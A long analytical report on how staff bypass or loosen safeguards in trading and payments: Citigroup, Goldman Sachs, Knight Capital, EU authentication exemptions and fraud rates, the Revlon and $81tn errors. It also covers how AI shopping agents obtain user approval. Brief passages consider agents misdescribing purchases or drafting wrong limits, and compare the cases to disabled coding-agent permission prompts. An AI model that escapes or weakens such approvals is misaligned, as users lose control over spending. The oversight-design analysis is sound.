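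The hard blocks that London did have were too loose. One stopped any single share order above $2bn, so a basket of several hundred orders could add up to hundreds of billions of dollars without triggering it. The 291 orders that got through averaged about $670m each. Citigroup cut the limit to $250m within days. Another hard block stopped orders larger than 95% of a stock's average daily volume, but it covered only orders sent straight to an exchange, not those sent through the trading algorithm. The FCA found that this block would also have stopped everything if it had covered both routes.

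Citigroup had loosened one of its limits before the incident. Its algorithm suspended trading in a stock if the price moved too far after the order arrived. The threshold was 5% until March 2020, when the electronic trading desk raised it to 15% because the pandemic had made prices unusually volatile. Nobody reviewed the new level until after the incident. At 15%, the control suspended only 8 of the orders, worth $2.4bn. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that a 5% threshold would have significantly reduced the amount sold.

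Raising the threshold in March 2020 may well have been sensible. When prices swing by 5% in an ordinary hour, a 5% limit will suspend sound orders, and staff must then release each one by hand. In the Citigroup case, this change comes closest to loosening a safeguard to avoid delays. But the damage in 2022 came from leaving the threshold raised for two years, and forgetting is a better explanation for that than hurry.

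### Was the Citigroup trader in a hurry?

The trader was hedging a client trade on a holiday morning, when the usual tool was unavailable, and clicked through both boxes quickly. Prices can move against a trader who waits, so the trader was probably under some time pressure. But neither regulator found that this pressure was why the trader clicked through, and the FCA classed the firm's breaches as negligent or inadvertent.

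Both regulators put more weight on the design of the warning box. The Prudential Regulation Authority criticised Citigroup for combining every kind of warning in one box and for letting traders override the soft ones without looking at them. Lawyers at Linklaters, in *The Citi fat finger fines ... and UI design*, went further and suggested that traders may have learned this habit from the screen, much as people learn to accept a website's terms and conditions.

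An earlier incident supports that suggestion. In November 2020, another trade on the same desk triggered a warning box about price limits. The trader closed the box and sent the orders, and it later turned out that a software change had applied the limits by mistake. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the trader said the box came up often because of problems with market data and price limits. If the box usually meant only that some data were missing, closing it was usually the right response, and traders had little reason to read it when it mattered.

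Citigroup also had reason to know that its soft limits were weak. In August 2020 its internal auditors reported that managers of its share-trading business in Europe, the Middle East and Africa did not monitor whether traders' overrides of soft limits were appropriate. The audit covered the order system that the trader used in 2022. If managers don't review overrides, a trader faces no consequences for a careless one unless the order turns out to be wrong.

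Two other episodes in the Prudential Regulation Authority's notice involve people changing the limits themselves. Between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup's equity derivatives traders made about 985 changes to a limit on the size of electronic price quotes. Each change needed a risk committee's approval, but the traders did not know this and never obtained it. Only 31 of the changes, about 3%, raised the permitted size. This fits better with traders routinely adjusting a setting because the software let them than with traders evading the committee to do bigger business, who would be expected to raise the limit far more often.

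In January 2021, Citigroup's business staff asked its technology team to switch off some checks that duplicated others earlier in the chain. Because of a software bug, this also switched off a separate control against repeated orders, along with checks on volume and price. Nobody noticed until May, when Citigroup's system began sending an exchange about 600 orders per second in a single stock and produced more than a million before staff stopped it. The exchange spotted the problem first because the disabled control could not alert Citigroup. Removing duplicate checks is a reasonable way to simplify a system, and nobody had decided to trade without the other protections.

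### Goldman Sachs, 20 August 2013

At Goldman Sachs, an employee lifted circuit breakers while they were blocking bad orders. The bank had just introduced software to match its own interest in trading options, which are contracts giving the holder the right to buy or sell a share at a set price, with orders from clients. Goldman's conditional offers were supposed to stay inside the bank until a suitable client order arrived. According to SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule*, a configuration error sent thousands of them to the exchanges before the market opened. The software had priced each one at $1.

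The SEC (2015) counted about 16,000 mispriced orders in less than an hour. Goldman had a price check that might have caught them, but its settings were much looser before the opening than during normal trading hours. The SEC found that price limits similar to the daytime ones would have intercepted thousands of the orders. Circuit breakers automatically shut off outgoing order messages once the rate passed a certain level, but an employee lifted the blocks by hand. SEC Actions recounts that this happened repeatedly before the opening and for two minutes after it.

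The employee worked in Mission Control, a unit that monitored Goldman's trading systems. According to *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015), a Reuters report in The Star, the SEC found that he lifted the breakers because he believed he had the authority and because nobody objected. ThinkAdvisor's *Goldman Sachs Pays Fine for Roiling Options Market in 2013* (2015) reported that he did not have authorisation from the options traders. Goldman had policies on who could lift the breakers and how, but the SEC found that the bank had not properly distributed them and that the responsible employees did not fully understand them.

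He also lacked the information to judge whether the breakers had caught a real fault. Goldman had switched to the new software the day before without notifying Mission Control, according to ThinkAdvisor. A burst of messages before the opening could mean a fault or a busy morning, and knowing about the new software would have given him good reason to suspect a fault. According to the SEC findings quoted in the National Law Review's *Bridging the Week* (2015), the colleague who configured the software did not fully understand how the new order flow worked, and nobody adequately reviewed his work before it went live.

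This is primarily a case of unclear authority. Lifting a breaker gets orders moving again, so a desire for speed may have played some part. But when the SEC announced the case, it listed the loose price checks, the poorly understood policies and the weak procedures for software changes, and did not mention haste. Staff may even have made some of the later overrides to protect the firm. Goldman began cancelling the bad orders before the market opened, and a limit on the rate of messages could in principle delay cancellations too. The published accounts don't show whether that happened.

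The employee took his colleagues' silence as permission. Goldman's rule apparently required someone's approval, but in practice it was enough that nobody objected, so the control had changed from a gate to a switch, in Baum and Laux's terms.

About 1.5 million options contracts traded within minutes of the market opening. Goldman lost $38m but could have lost $500m if the exchanges had not cancelled or repriced many of the trades under their rules on obvious errors. It paid a $7m penalty without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

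### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a US broker, suffered a much larger loss a year earlier without anybody overriding anything. The firm had left an old, defective function in the program that routed its orders to exchanges. In late July 2012, Knight incorrectly installed new code in that program, and when the market opened on 1 August, some customers' orders set off the old function. The program no longer registered when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more. The SEC (2013) found that it sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight lost more than $460m.

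Before the market opened, one of Knight's systems had sent a group of employees 97 automated emails that referred to the routing program and identified an error. Nobody acted on them, and Knight missed a chance to find the fault. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and no order waited for a reply, so an employee who left them unread was not approving anything. The 711 warnings at Citigroup were different because the trader had to click twice before any order could leave.

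The SEC mainly criticised Knight for lacking controls that would have worked without anyone's attention. Knight had no adequate check comparing the orders leaving the routing program with those entering it. It had not connected its capital thresholds to the flow of orders, so passing a threshold did not stop the trading. Knight was preparing for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange and presumably had a date to meet, but in its announcement the SEC attributed the failure to poor safeguards, not rushed work. The case was the SEC's first enforcement action under the market access rule, and Knight paid $12m to settle it.

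Not every trading disaster is evidence about bypass. Knight's loss was roughly ten times Citigroup's, but it was not a case of people defeating a safeguard.

### Goldman's F3 key, 2008 to 2013

The best evidence that a heavy workload led staff to skip a review comes from short selling. A short seller sells shares it has borrowed, or expects to borrow, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. Before a US broker accepts such an order, it must have reasonable grounds to believe that it can borrow the shares in time to deliver them. The broker's confirmation that it can do so is called a "locate".

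The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2016) describes how Goldman Sachs handled these requests. Each morning, banks and other brokers reported how many shares they had available to lend. Goldman's software granted requests from that supply and subtracted every share it promised, whether or not the client used it. When the software's count for a stock reached zero, it held further requests for a team of ten to twelve people, who were supposed to look for another source of shares, for instance by contacting lenders.

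At the peak, Goldman received about 250,000 requests a day, and the software passed more than 20,000 of them to the team. Twelve people doing nothing else for eight hours would have had about 17 seconds for each request. But the team could select a group of requests and press F3, which made the software grant them from the morning's supply without subtracting what it had already promised. Staff sometimes selected 3,000 to 4,000 requests at once. One person granted more than 5,486 locates in 35 minutes, or about 2.6 per second.

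The team used F3 for about 98% of the requests it received and typically did not review them further. This was batch approval on a very large scale, and the SEC found that the team used the key to compensate for the volume of requests. No other trading case here has as clear a finding that people bypassed a review because they could not keep up with it.

The staff believed the software was too cautious, because clients used only a small fraction of the shares they reserved. If clients use one share in ten, for example, a broker can promise the same supply several times over and still deliver. Goldman was generally able to deliver on time, and its rate of failed deliveries stayed low throughout the period. So most of the requests the software held back probably needed no human review.

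That argument is weaker for stocks on a public list of those with substantial delivery failures. The team used F3 to grant about 488 requests a day for shares of these stocks, where a general belief that the shares would be delivered was no substitute for checking. The team also never wrote down its reasons. The rule required reasonable grounds before each sale, so a good delivery record did not excuse the missing review.

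Goldman's managers contributed to the problem. The bank learned in early 2011 that the software was sending the team more requests than staff could handle individually, but it left the use of F3 unchanged while it spent the next two and a half years building and testing a replacement. The new software sent the team far fewer requests. Goldman then dropped the F3 function and required staff to find and record a specific source of shares for each request. These changes came after more than four years of mass approvals.

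Outsiders would also have found it hard to tell which requests staff had pushed through with F3, because Goldman's log marked them "autolocate", the same word it used for requests the software had granted. When SEC examiners asked about the process in 2013, Goldman's reply gave them the incorrect impression that the team had reviewed each request individually. Goldman paid $15m to settle the case, again without admitting or denying the findings.

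### What wider reviews of trading firms found

The Goldman order is unusual because it gives an override rate, though only for one team at one bank. The other cases each describe one morning when something went wrong and, like the incident reports on coding agents, can't show how often people override warnings.

Regulators sometimes examine firms that have not had an accident. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (August 2025) covered ten firms of different sizes that trade with their own money. The regulator read each firm's latest self-assessment under RTS 6 and the supporting documents, requested data and held meetings. All ten firms had adequate pre-trade controls. At many, the controls sat on an internal server, so an order that breached a limit could not leave the firm.

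Ten firms are too few to say much about the industry. The FCA found none of them inadequate, but even if it had picked them at random, up to about a quarter of all such firms could still have inadequate controls. The firms also differ from Citigroup's London desk, where a person typed orders into a form. The FCA published no figures on how often staff at the ten firms override or change a limit, so its finding covers only whether suitable controls exist.

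The weaknesses the FCA did find resemble those at Goldman and Citigroup. Some firms had not made clear or documented who was responsible for pre-trade and post-trade controls. Some compliance staff had a poor understanding of how the controls worked, and some firms' lists of algorithms did not include who was approved to operate them. An employee who has minutes to decide whether to unblock a flow of orders needs to know whose decision it is, and at these firms they might not have been able to find out from the documents. These weaknesses do not show that anyone at the firms lifted a limit without permission.

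US examiners report similar problems. FINRA's guidance on the *Market Access Rule* lists firms that set no reasonable pre-trade limits, set limits at unreasonable levels for their business, or could not document why the levels were reasonable. Another edition describes firms without adequate procedures for changing credit and capital thresholds during the day. Such procedures should cover who approves a change, why the firm made it, and how a temporary change is reversed. Citigroup had a similar problem with reversing a change to a different kind of limit, a price control that went from 5% to 15% and stayed there for two years. FINRA does not say how many firms had each failing, so its findings show that the problem extends beyond one bank but not how common it is.

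## What happens in payments when a confirmation is skipped or given without checking?

The trading cases describe individual failures in detail but give almost no rates. European payment firms must report twice a year how many payments they confirmed with the customer, how many they let through without that check, and how much fraud occurred in each group. The figures cover more than 100 billion card payments a year. Firms that skip the check usually do so legally.

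### What the payer confirms

Strong customer authentication (SCA) is the European requirement that payers prove their identity with two independent factors of different kinds, unless an exemption applies. A factor can be something only the payer knows, such as a password, something only the payer has, such as a phone, or something the payer is, such as a fingerprint. Someone buying a €180 coat online might get a message in their bank's app with the shop's name and the price, and approve it with a fingerprint on their registered phone. For online payments, approval creates a code that works only for that amount and payee, so a thief who intercepts it can't use it to pay someone else.

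The buyer therefore proves their identity and can also check the amount before paying. A buyer who touches the sensor without reading the price gives only nominal approval, but still proves their identity, which is the main purpose of the law.

### Why firms want fewer confirmations

A customer who has to confirm a payment may give up because their phone is in another room or the app won't load. Suppose a shop earns €10 on each €100 order, and skipping the confirmation adds fraud worth 0.08% of sales, or 8 cents per order. If the confirmation drives away one customer in 125, the shop also loses an average of 8 cents in profit per order. If it drives away more, the shop earns more by skipping it. A shop that earns only €2 per order would break even at one customer in 25. Sellers of high-margin goods such as downloads therefore have more reason to skip confirmations than sellers of low-margin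 goods such as televisions.

European law partly reflects this reasoning, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lists the exemptions from SCA. Contactless payments of up to €50 and online payments of up to €30 can go through without it, although a run of them eventually triggers a check. Toll gates and parking machines are exempt because stopping to authenticate there is impractical. Transfers between a customer's own accounts at the same bank are also exempt, as are some secure systems companies use to pay each other.

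Two of the exemptions let a customer authenticate once to cover later payments, either by putting a payee on a trusted list or by setting up a series of identical payments. Payments that a merchant initiates under an earlier agreement, such as a subscription, work similarly, although legally they fall outside the SCA requirement rather than being exempt from it.

A payment firm that uses an exemption to skip SCA is liable for any unauthorised payment that results. If a thief buys the coat with stolen card details, the firm bears the loss, not the cardholder. Either the cardholder's bank or the shop's payment firm can propose skipping the check, but the bank can still insist on it. Liability gives the firm a stronger incentive to be careful than most developers have when they turn off a coding agent's permission prompts, since the data they lose may belong to an employer or a customer. But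 the liability covers only payments the customer did not authorise, which leaves out many scams.

### The exemption a firm has to earn

The risk-analysis exemption allows firms to skip SCA on online payments of up to €500, but only while their fraud stays low. The regulation sets these limits:

| Largest payment that can skip SCA | Highest fraud rate allowed, online card payments | Highest fraud rate allowed, online credit transfers |
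|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

For the €180 coat, the process works like this:

1. The firm divides the value of fraudulent online card payments by the value of all its online card payments over the past quarter.
2. It compares the result with the table. To skip SCA on €180, it needs a rate of 0.06% or less.
3. It analyses the payment itself in real time. Unusual spending, an unfamiliar device, signs of malicious software, a known fraud pattern or an odd location rules out the exemption.
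4. If nothing looks wrong, the firm can let the payment through without asking the customer.
5. It recalculates its fraud rate every quarter. If the rate exceeds the limit, the firm must tell its regulator, and after two quarters in a row it must stop using the exemption at that level. It can start again after a quarter back within the limit.

The rate in the first step covers both payments with SCA and exempted ones, according to the rule's text in Better Regulation's *Calculation of fraud rates*. A firm can therefore have more fraud on exempted payments if it has less on the rest. Suppose it loses €18,000 to fraud on €60m of online card payments with SCA, and €36,000 on another €40m without SCA. The fraud rate is 0.09% on the exempted payments but 0.054% overall, so the firm can keep skipping SCA on payments of up to €250.

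The limits are hard to meet for cards. The European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* gives an average fraud rate of 0.091% for online and other remote card payments in 2024. A firm with that rate could skip SCA only for payments up to €100. The comparison is rough because the average includes purchases from shops outside Europe, but it suggests that a firm needs a fraud rate clearly below average to exempt larger payments.

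### Card fraud with and without SCA

In 2024, 40% of electronic card payments by number, and 64% by value, used strong customer authentication (SCA), so the average payment with SCA was about 2.7 times as large as the average payment without it. Many of the payments without SCA were small contactless purchases in shops.

Card fraud rates within the European Economic Area (EEA, the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) were about twice as high without SCA as with it. Where the shop's payment firm was outside the EEA, the rates without SCA were three times as high by value and four times as high by number of payments. These figures support SCA, but they don't measure its effect on any particular payment. Each group mixes purchases in shops with purchases online, and online fraud rates were 13 times higher by value.

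The EBA and ECB also report that card fraud was 17 times higher when the other payment firm was outside the EEA than for domestic payments, and they suggest this may be because SCA is not required there. Something else about those purchases must also attract fraud, because even payments with SCA had much higher fraud rates outside the EEA than within it.

For remote card payments without SCA, fraud rates ranged from 0.01% to 0.17% by value, depending on why the firm had skipped the check. The rate for all card payments was 0.033%. That makes most of the exemptions look dangerous, but the 0.033% includes purchases in shops, where fraud is rare. The average for remote card payments, 0.091%, is a fairer comparison. The three most common reasons for skipping SCA on these payments were:

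| Reason for skipping SCA | Share of remote card payments without SCA, 2024 | Fraud rate by value, first half of 2024 | Fraud rate by value, second half of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis | 29% | 0.09% | 0.08% |
| Reported as outside the SCA rules | 26% | 0.18% | 0.16% |
| Merchant-initiated | 22% | 0.15% | 0.12% |

Payments exempted from strong customer authentication (SCA) through risk analysis had about the same fraud rate as remote card payments in general. This is a reasonably good result for a check that never involves the customer. However, firms exempt these payments because they look safe, and SCA might have reduced the fraud further.

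The payments that firms reported as outside the rules had the highest fraud rate. Some are correctly classified, such as telephone orders and purchases from shops outside the EEA. But the EBA and ECB consider the 26% share high, given their earlier guidance on what counts, and want further investigation of whether firms have applied the rules correctly. If some firms are mislabelling payments, they are skipping the check without qualifying for an exemption. Forbidden bypassing of the check seems more likely here than elsewhere in the payment data, but the figures can't separate it from lawful exclusions or reporting errors.

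Fraudsters also adapt to the exemptions. EBA (2025) warned in an accompanying press release that new types of fraud often target exempted payments or manipulate legitimate users into authenticating fraudulent ones. An exemption that is safe when firms introduce it may become less safe as criminals learn where it applies. A coding agent that deletes the wrong folder, by contrast, is not looking for actions that skip confirmation.

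### Why transfers show more fraud with SCA

In 2024, customers used strong customer authentication (SCA) for 77% of electronic bank transfers by value. Unlike card payments, authenticated bank transfers, which the EBA and ECB call credit transfers, had higher fraud rates than transfers exempted from SCA.

The EBA and ECB explain this by the kinds of transfers involved. Banks tend to apply SCA to larger or riskier transfers, while many exempted transfers go between a customer's own accounts or through secure corporate systems that criminals rarely target. A check can therefore reduce fraud and still look harmful in such data. Suppose fraud on €1bn of transfers to new payees would be €40,000 without SCA and €20,000 with it, while fraud on €1bn of transfers between customers' own accounts is €1,000. If the bank applies SCA only to the transfers to new payees, their fraud rate is 0.002%, 20 times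 the 0.0001% rate for the unchecked transfers, even though SCA halved the fraud on them. The same kind of selection may have made manual approval look worse than auto mode in Anthropic's data on coding sessions.

Exempted transfers to trusted payees had a fraud rate of about 0.004%, compared with 0.001% for transfers overall. A customer who has added a fraudster to their trusted list can keep paying them without another prompt. Among remote card payments, though, those to trusted payees had one of the lowest fraud rates, between 0.02% and 0.03%. The safety of a standing permission depends heavily on how well the customer judged the payee at the start.

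Banks rarely use the risk-analysis exemption for transfers, although its use is growing. Fraud limits are probably not the reason, because the average fraud rate for remote transfers, about 0.001%, is well below the 0.005% needed to skip SCA on payments of up to €500. The EBA and ECB suggest banks may be putting security ahead of convenience. Another possible reason is that a bank takes on liability if it skips the check and risks fewer lost sales than a shop if it doesn't, because a customer who wants to pay the rent will usually put up with a prompt.

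This suggests that firms don't always remove a confirmation when they can. Payment firms often use the risk-analysis exemption for online card purchases, where a prompt can lose a sale, but rarely for transfers, where a prompt probably costs them little. The pattern fits a commercial motive for skipping checks, but caution could also explain some of the difference, because the average fraudulent transfer is €2,155, compared with €76 for the average fraudulent card payment.

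### When the real customer approves the fraud

Manipulation of the payer accounted for 74% of transfer fraud by value in 2024, up from 65% in 2023. Typically, a caller pretends to be from the victim's bank and persuades them to move their savings to a "safe" account. The victim then logs in, enters the payment and authenticates it with both factors. SCA has worked as an identity check, because the payer is the customer.

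These approvals aren't necessarily given without checking. A victim can read the amount and account number carefully and still approve the payment, because they believe the caller's false story about who owns the account. Making people read the prompt more slowly wouldn't correct that belief, though a prompt with better information might.

Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check whether the payee's name matches the account number before sending a euro transfer. The Portuguese central bank's service ran this check on 404 million payments in its first year, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). A mismatch gives the payer a specific reason to stop, although a persuasive caller may have an explanation ready.

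Customers bore about 85% of losses from transfer fraud in 2024, compared with 38% for card fraud. The EBA and ECB suggest that some firms may treat every transfer with strong customer authentication (SCA) as one the customer authorised, which usually leaves the customer with the loss. Under the same EU law, payment firms bore about 40% of transfer losses in Austria, while customers bore more than 80% in most other countries. Skipping a confirmation can make a firm liable, and obtaining one can help it argue that the customer should pay, so a bank may want the confirmation even when it does little to stop the fraud.

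### The reforms in late 2026

The EU is replacing its payment rules, but the new ones are not yet law. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0. The European Parliament's economic committee approved the text on 1 December, and Parliament's calendar lists a final vote for 14 December. Most of the rules would apply 21 months after they enter into force, so they are unlikely to affect customers before the second half of 2028.

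The reform keeps the two-factor requirement. According to legal commentary published by Mondaq, the compromise explains in more detail how exemptions such as risk analysis and trusted payees should apply, and gives a clearer legal basis for letting another company carry out the authentication. These details may matter when AI agents start making purchases, since strong customer authentication (SCA) is designed for a person who can respond.

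The larger change is a refund right for customers who approve a fraudulent payment themselves. If a fraudster poses as the customer's own bank, using a phone number or address that appears to be the bank's, the bank must refund the full amount. It has 15 business days to pay or explain its refusal, and it can refuse only if it has objective reasons to suspect fraud or gross negligence by the customer. The right doesn't cover someone who pays a fraudster posing as a police officer or a relative. Huertas, Schwerdtfeger and Schmidt (2026), in *The PSR and PSD3 move forward*, add that payment firms on both sides will have to monitor each payment and will be strictly liable if that monitoring fails.

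Another rule delays increases to the spending limits that customers will be able to set for themselves. If a customer raises a limit by phone or in an app, the higher limit takes effect after four hours by default. Customers can shorten or switch off the delay, but that change also takes effect only after the existing delay has passed. This means a caller who persuades someone to raise their limit can't empty the account during the same conversation.

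Alves (2026), in *BdP diz que acórdão do TJUE sobre fraudes confirma o que já*, reports on an EU court ruling that banks must refund fraud at once, even where there are signs that the customer was negligent. The bank can reclaim the money if it proves fraud or gross negligence.

Britain has made payment firms bear more of the cost when a customer is tricked into confirming a payment, but has also given them more freedom to skip the confirmation. Since October 2024, its Payment Systems Regulator has required firms to refund most people tricked into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving firms splitting the cost. This covers many scams that the EU's new refund right would not. In December 2025, the FCA decided to let firms set their own limits for contactless payments from March 2026, in place of a fixed cap of £100.

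### Three approvals for the Revlon payment

Banks also require their own staff to confirm payments. For large payments, one employee typically enters the details, a colleague checks them, and sometimes a third person gives final approval. No caller is deceiving these employees, and their job is to look for mistakes.

In August 2020, Citibank was handling a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. It meant to send the lenders about $7.8m in interest, but sent them nearly $900m, including principal that wasn't due for another three years. Three people had approved the payment. Judge Jesse Furman, who heard the later lawsuit in New York, described what the three did in a February 2021 ruling.

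The simplest way to make the interest payment in Citibank's software was to enter the loan as if Revlon were repaying all of it, and then divert the principal to an internal account at the bank. Diverting it required changing three fields. A contractor in India entered the payment and changed only the field labelled "principal". The colleague who checked the entry saw that setting and also believed it was enough. A senior manager in Delaware then approved the payment, replying that the principal was going to the internal account.

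The software gave one more warning, that money would leave the bank, and asked whether to continue, but it didn't give the amount. The checker, who expected money to leave for the real interest payment, clicked "yes". The warning would have looked the same if everything had been correct.

The reviewers seem to have examined the payment before approving it. The manager addressed exactly the right question but got the answer wrong. All three reviews failed because the reviewers shared the same false belief about the software. Three reviewers who each independently miss one mistake in ten will all miss only one in a thousand, but extra reviewers add almost nothing when everyone relies on the same wrong understanding. A warning that showed $900m would probably have helped more than a fourth approver.

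Lenders kept about $500m of the money, and Furman ruled they could keep it. An appeals court reversed the ruling 3–0 in September 2022, according to Claims Journal's *Citigroup Wins Appeal Over Mistaken $500 Million Revlon Wire Transfer* (2022). By then the mistake had contributed to the departure of Citigroup's chief executive and to orders from regulators that the bank fix its controls.

### The $81 trillion credit

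Citigroup made a much larger mistake in April 2024, although no money left the bank. The mistake began with four payments totalling $280 to a customer's account in Brazil, according to *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in ‘near miss’* (Gandel and Franklin, 2025). A screening system held the payments as possible sanctions violations. Staff soon cleared them, but they remained stuck, so the technology team told a payments employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used back-up screen.

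The amount field on that screen already contained 15 zeros, which the employee had to delete but didn't. A second official, whose job was to check the transaction, missed the error and approved the transaction for processing the next morning. The bank then credited the customer's account with $81 trillion. Ninety minutes later, a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances, and staff reversed the credit several hours after that.

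This looks more like nominal approval than the Revlon payment does, because nobody needed special knowledge of the software to see that $81 trillion was wrong. But Gandel and Franklin don't describe how the amount appeared to the second official, and they report that people familiar with the incident partly blamed a cumbersome interface. They mention no deadline or heavy workload. The payments had been stuck for weeks, which gave staff a reason to use the back-up screen but doesn't explain why the second official missed the amount.

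The employee who caught the mistake was looking at balances, not at the payment form. The Citigroup trader in 2022 also found the error in a separate report, after missing it on the order screen. Checking a different record can reveal a mistake that the original screen obscured, but usually only after the action has gone through. Finding the mistake late was enough for a credit between two of Citigroup's own ledger accounts, and Citigroup said its controls would also have stopped any money from leaving. Revlon's lenders already had the money, so finding that mistake late would not have been enough.

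Gandel and Franklin also saw an internal report of 10 near misses of $1bn or more at Citigroup in 2024, down from 13 the year before. Former regulators and bank risk managers told them that near misses of this size were unusual among US banks, but banks don't have to report them, so no comprehensive public data exists for comparison. Like other incident counts, this one leaves out the mistakes that checkers caught in time, so it can't show how often the checks work.

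## Do AI agents that spend money still ask a person first?

In the Revlon case, people entered a payment into software and other people approved it. When an AI agent shops, the software chooses the purchase and fills in the payment, so approving it may be the only thing a person does. In late 2026, whether the agent must wait for approval depends mostly on the payment system. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on 13 November, requires approval for every purchase. Standards from Google and Mastercard also let users approve a set of limits in advance, so the agent can buy within them without asking each time. A cryptocurrency wallet may have no approval step unless its developer adds one.

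### How an agent pays

Payment companies let an agent pay with a token, a substitute card number that they can restrict. Giving the agent the actual card number would be simpler, but the agent, or anyone who tricked it, could then use the card anywhere. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a wallet that uses such tokens, built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa.

The user adds a card once, and the agent finds something to buy. As Constantin explains in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (2026), the user then reviews the items, total and card, and approves the purchase with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan. The card network issues a token only after this approval, and the shop charges the token like any other card. Each approval creates a record of what the user allowed.

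The alternative is a standing permission, such as "buy groceries for up to $100 a week", which lets the agent decide on each purchase. Constantin reports that OpenAI expects users, over time, to hand purchases over entirely and set limits on spending, categories or time periods. The check on every purchase may therefore not last beyond the launch period.

### Two tickets for at most $1,000

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for signing in without passwords. The protocol relies on mandates, which are signed records of what a user has authorised an agent to buy and within what limits. Each purchase needs two mandates. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, says the Checkout Mandate covers what the user wants to buy and the Payment Mandate covers how they want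 to pay.

The AP2 documentation gives the example of a user who asks an agent for two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000. Suppose the tickets are already on sale and the user is present. The agent assembles a basket of two tickets at $470 each plus $40 in fees, and the merchant signs it, committing to supply them for $980. The user sees the final basket on a screen and approves it with a fingerprint. Ordinary code, not a language model, must run this screen, so the model can't misdescribe the purchase when the user approves it. The signed mandates contain a value computed from the basket's contents, which no longer matches if anyone changes the basket.

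If the tickets go on sale tomorrow, when the user will be busy, the purchase works differently:

1. The agent repeats back what it thinks the user wants and drafts the conditions, such as two tickets from this merchant for at most $1,000 in total.
2. The user approves the conditions with a fingerprint. The mandates are "open" because there is no basket yet, and they name the agent's digital key so that no other software can use them.
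3. When the tickets go on sale, the agent obtains a signed basket from the merchant and signs "closed" mandates for it with its own key.
4. The merchant and the firm that supplies the card details check the purchase against the conditions. A total of $980 passes and a total of $1,020 fails.
5. If the merchant isn't sure the basket meets the request, it can return an error that brings the user back to approve the final basket.

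Software can easily check the price limit, but not whether a ticket is "near the main stage". The current version of AP2 defines conditions for particular merchants and for particular items, which it identifies by number. Someone must therefore turn "near the main stage" into a list of acceptable tickets, or define a new kind of condition, before the merchant's software can enforce it. The merchant's right to call the user back is meant for such cases, and the documentation gives the example of a request that names no specific product. But a merchant who does this may lose the sale, as a shop may by asking for strong customer authentication (SCA).

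The agent also drafts the conditions. If it takes "no more than $1,000" to mean $1,000 per ticket, it will propose a limit of $2,000, and every later check will enforce the wrong limit. The user can catch the mistake only on the approval screen.

A mandate can also cover repeated purchases. One that allows up to $1,000 a month for twelve months authorises as much as $12,000 unless it also sets a total budget. AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows.

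### What other payment systems require

Before ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in autumn 2025 but quickly moved away from it, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). For purchases inside ChatGPT, OpenAI's *Key concepts* describes a payment token with a maximum charge and an expiry, which OpenAI sets based on what the user has selected to buy. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* limits each token to a single use. The payment company Stripe built the first compatible token.

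Stripe enforces such limits itself. A talk summary from AI Engineer (2026), a conference for software developers, describes a demonstration in which a seller tried to charge $50 to a token with a $25 limit and Stripe refused. That limit would not have stopped a $20 charge for the wrong product. The summary treats checking that a payment is for the right product as a separate problem, which AP2 tries to solve by tying each mandate to a basket.

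The card networks generally ask the user to approve an instruction, and this approval may come before the agent has chosen what to buy. Visa requires consumer-approved purchase instructions and passkeys, which are sign-in keys stored on the user's device. According to Visa, the passkey check happens when the user asks the agent to buy something. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* describes a similar planned system in which agents buy only after "explicit approval of a purchase intent".

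Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google, has two modes much like AP2's. According to a copy of its technical summary on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, approval of a final purchase lasts about 15 minutes, while approval of conditions lasts 24 hours to 30 days. The user may no longer want the item by the end of that period. The Paypers, a payments news site, reports that merchants can use the signed record to decide whether to ask for further confirmation. The European purchases that Mastercard describes are still controlled live transactions in which banks used passkeys.

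The x402 protocol, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced in 2025, is mainly for software that buys from other software. When an agent requests data from a website, the site replies with a price and the web error code 402, which means "payment required". The agent's wallet signs a payment, and the agent repeats the request with the payment attached. No step requires a person, so any request for confirmation has to come from the wallet or the developer's own code. The documentation for AP2 includes a sample purchase through x402 with nobody present, which shows that developers can combine x402 with signed limits.

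An obvious reason to leave people out of these payments is that confirming each one takes too long. If an agent buys 500 pieces of data at a cent each, the total is $5, but a person who spent five seconds confirming each purchase would need about 42 minutes. A limit on total spending makes far more sense here than a prompt for every payment.

Cryptocurrency wallets for AI agents go further, because they can also let an agent trade or send money to anyone. OECD's *TON and Telegram Launch Autonomous AI Agents for Blockchain Transactions*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, describes wallets for the messaging app Telegram that let agents trade and transfer funds without approval for each action. The database lists them as a hazard and reports no harm.

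| System | What the user approves | Can the agent buy later without asking again? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Wallet | Each final purchase | No |
| OpenAI and Stripe's payment token | The items selected in ChatGPT | No, the token works once |
| AP2 | The final basket, or conditions | Yes, if the user approved conditions |
| Visa | A purchase instruction | Yes, within the instruction |
| Mastercard's Verifiable Intent | The final purchase, or conditions | Yes, for up to 30 days |
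| American Express (planned) | A purchase intent | Yes, within the intent |
| x402 | Nothing, unless the wallet or developer adds a check | Yes |
| TON and Telegram's agent wallets | Not each action | Yes |

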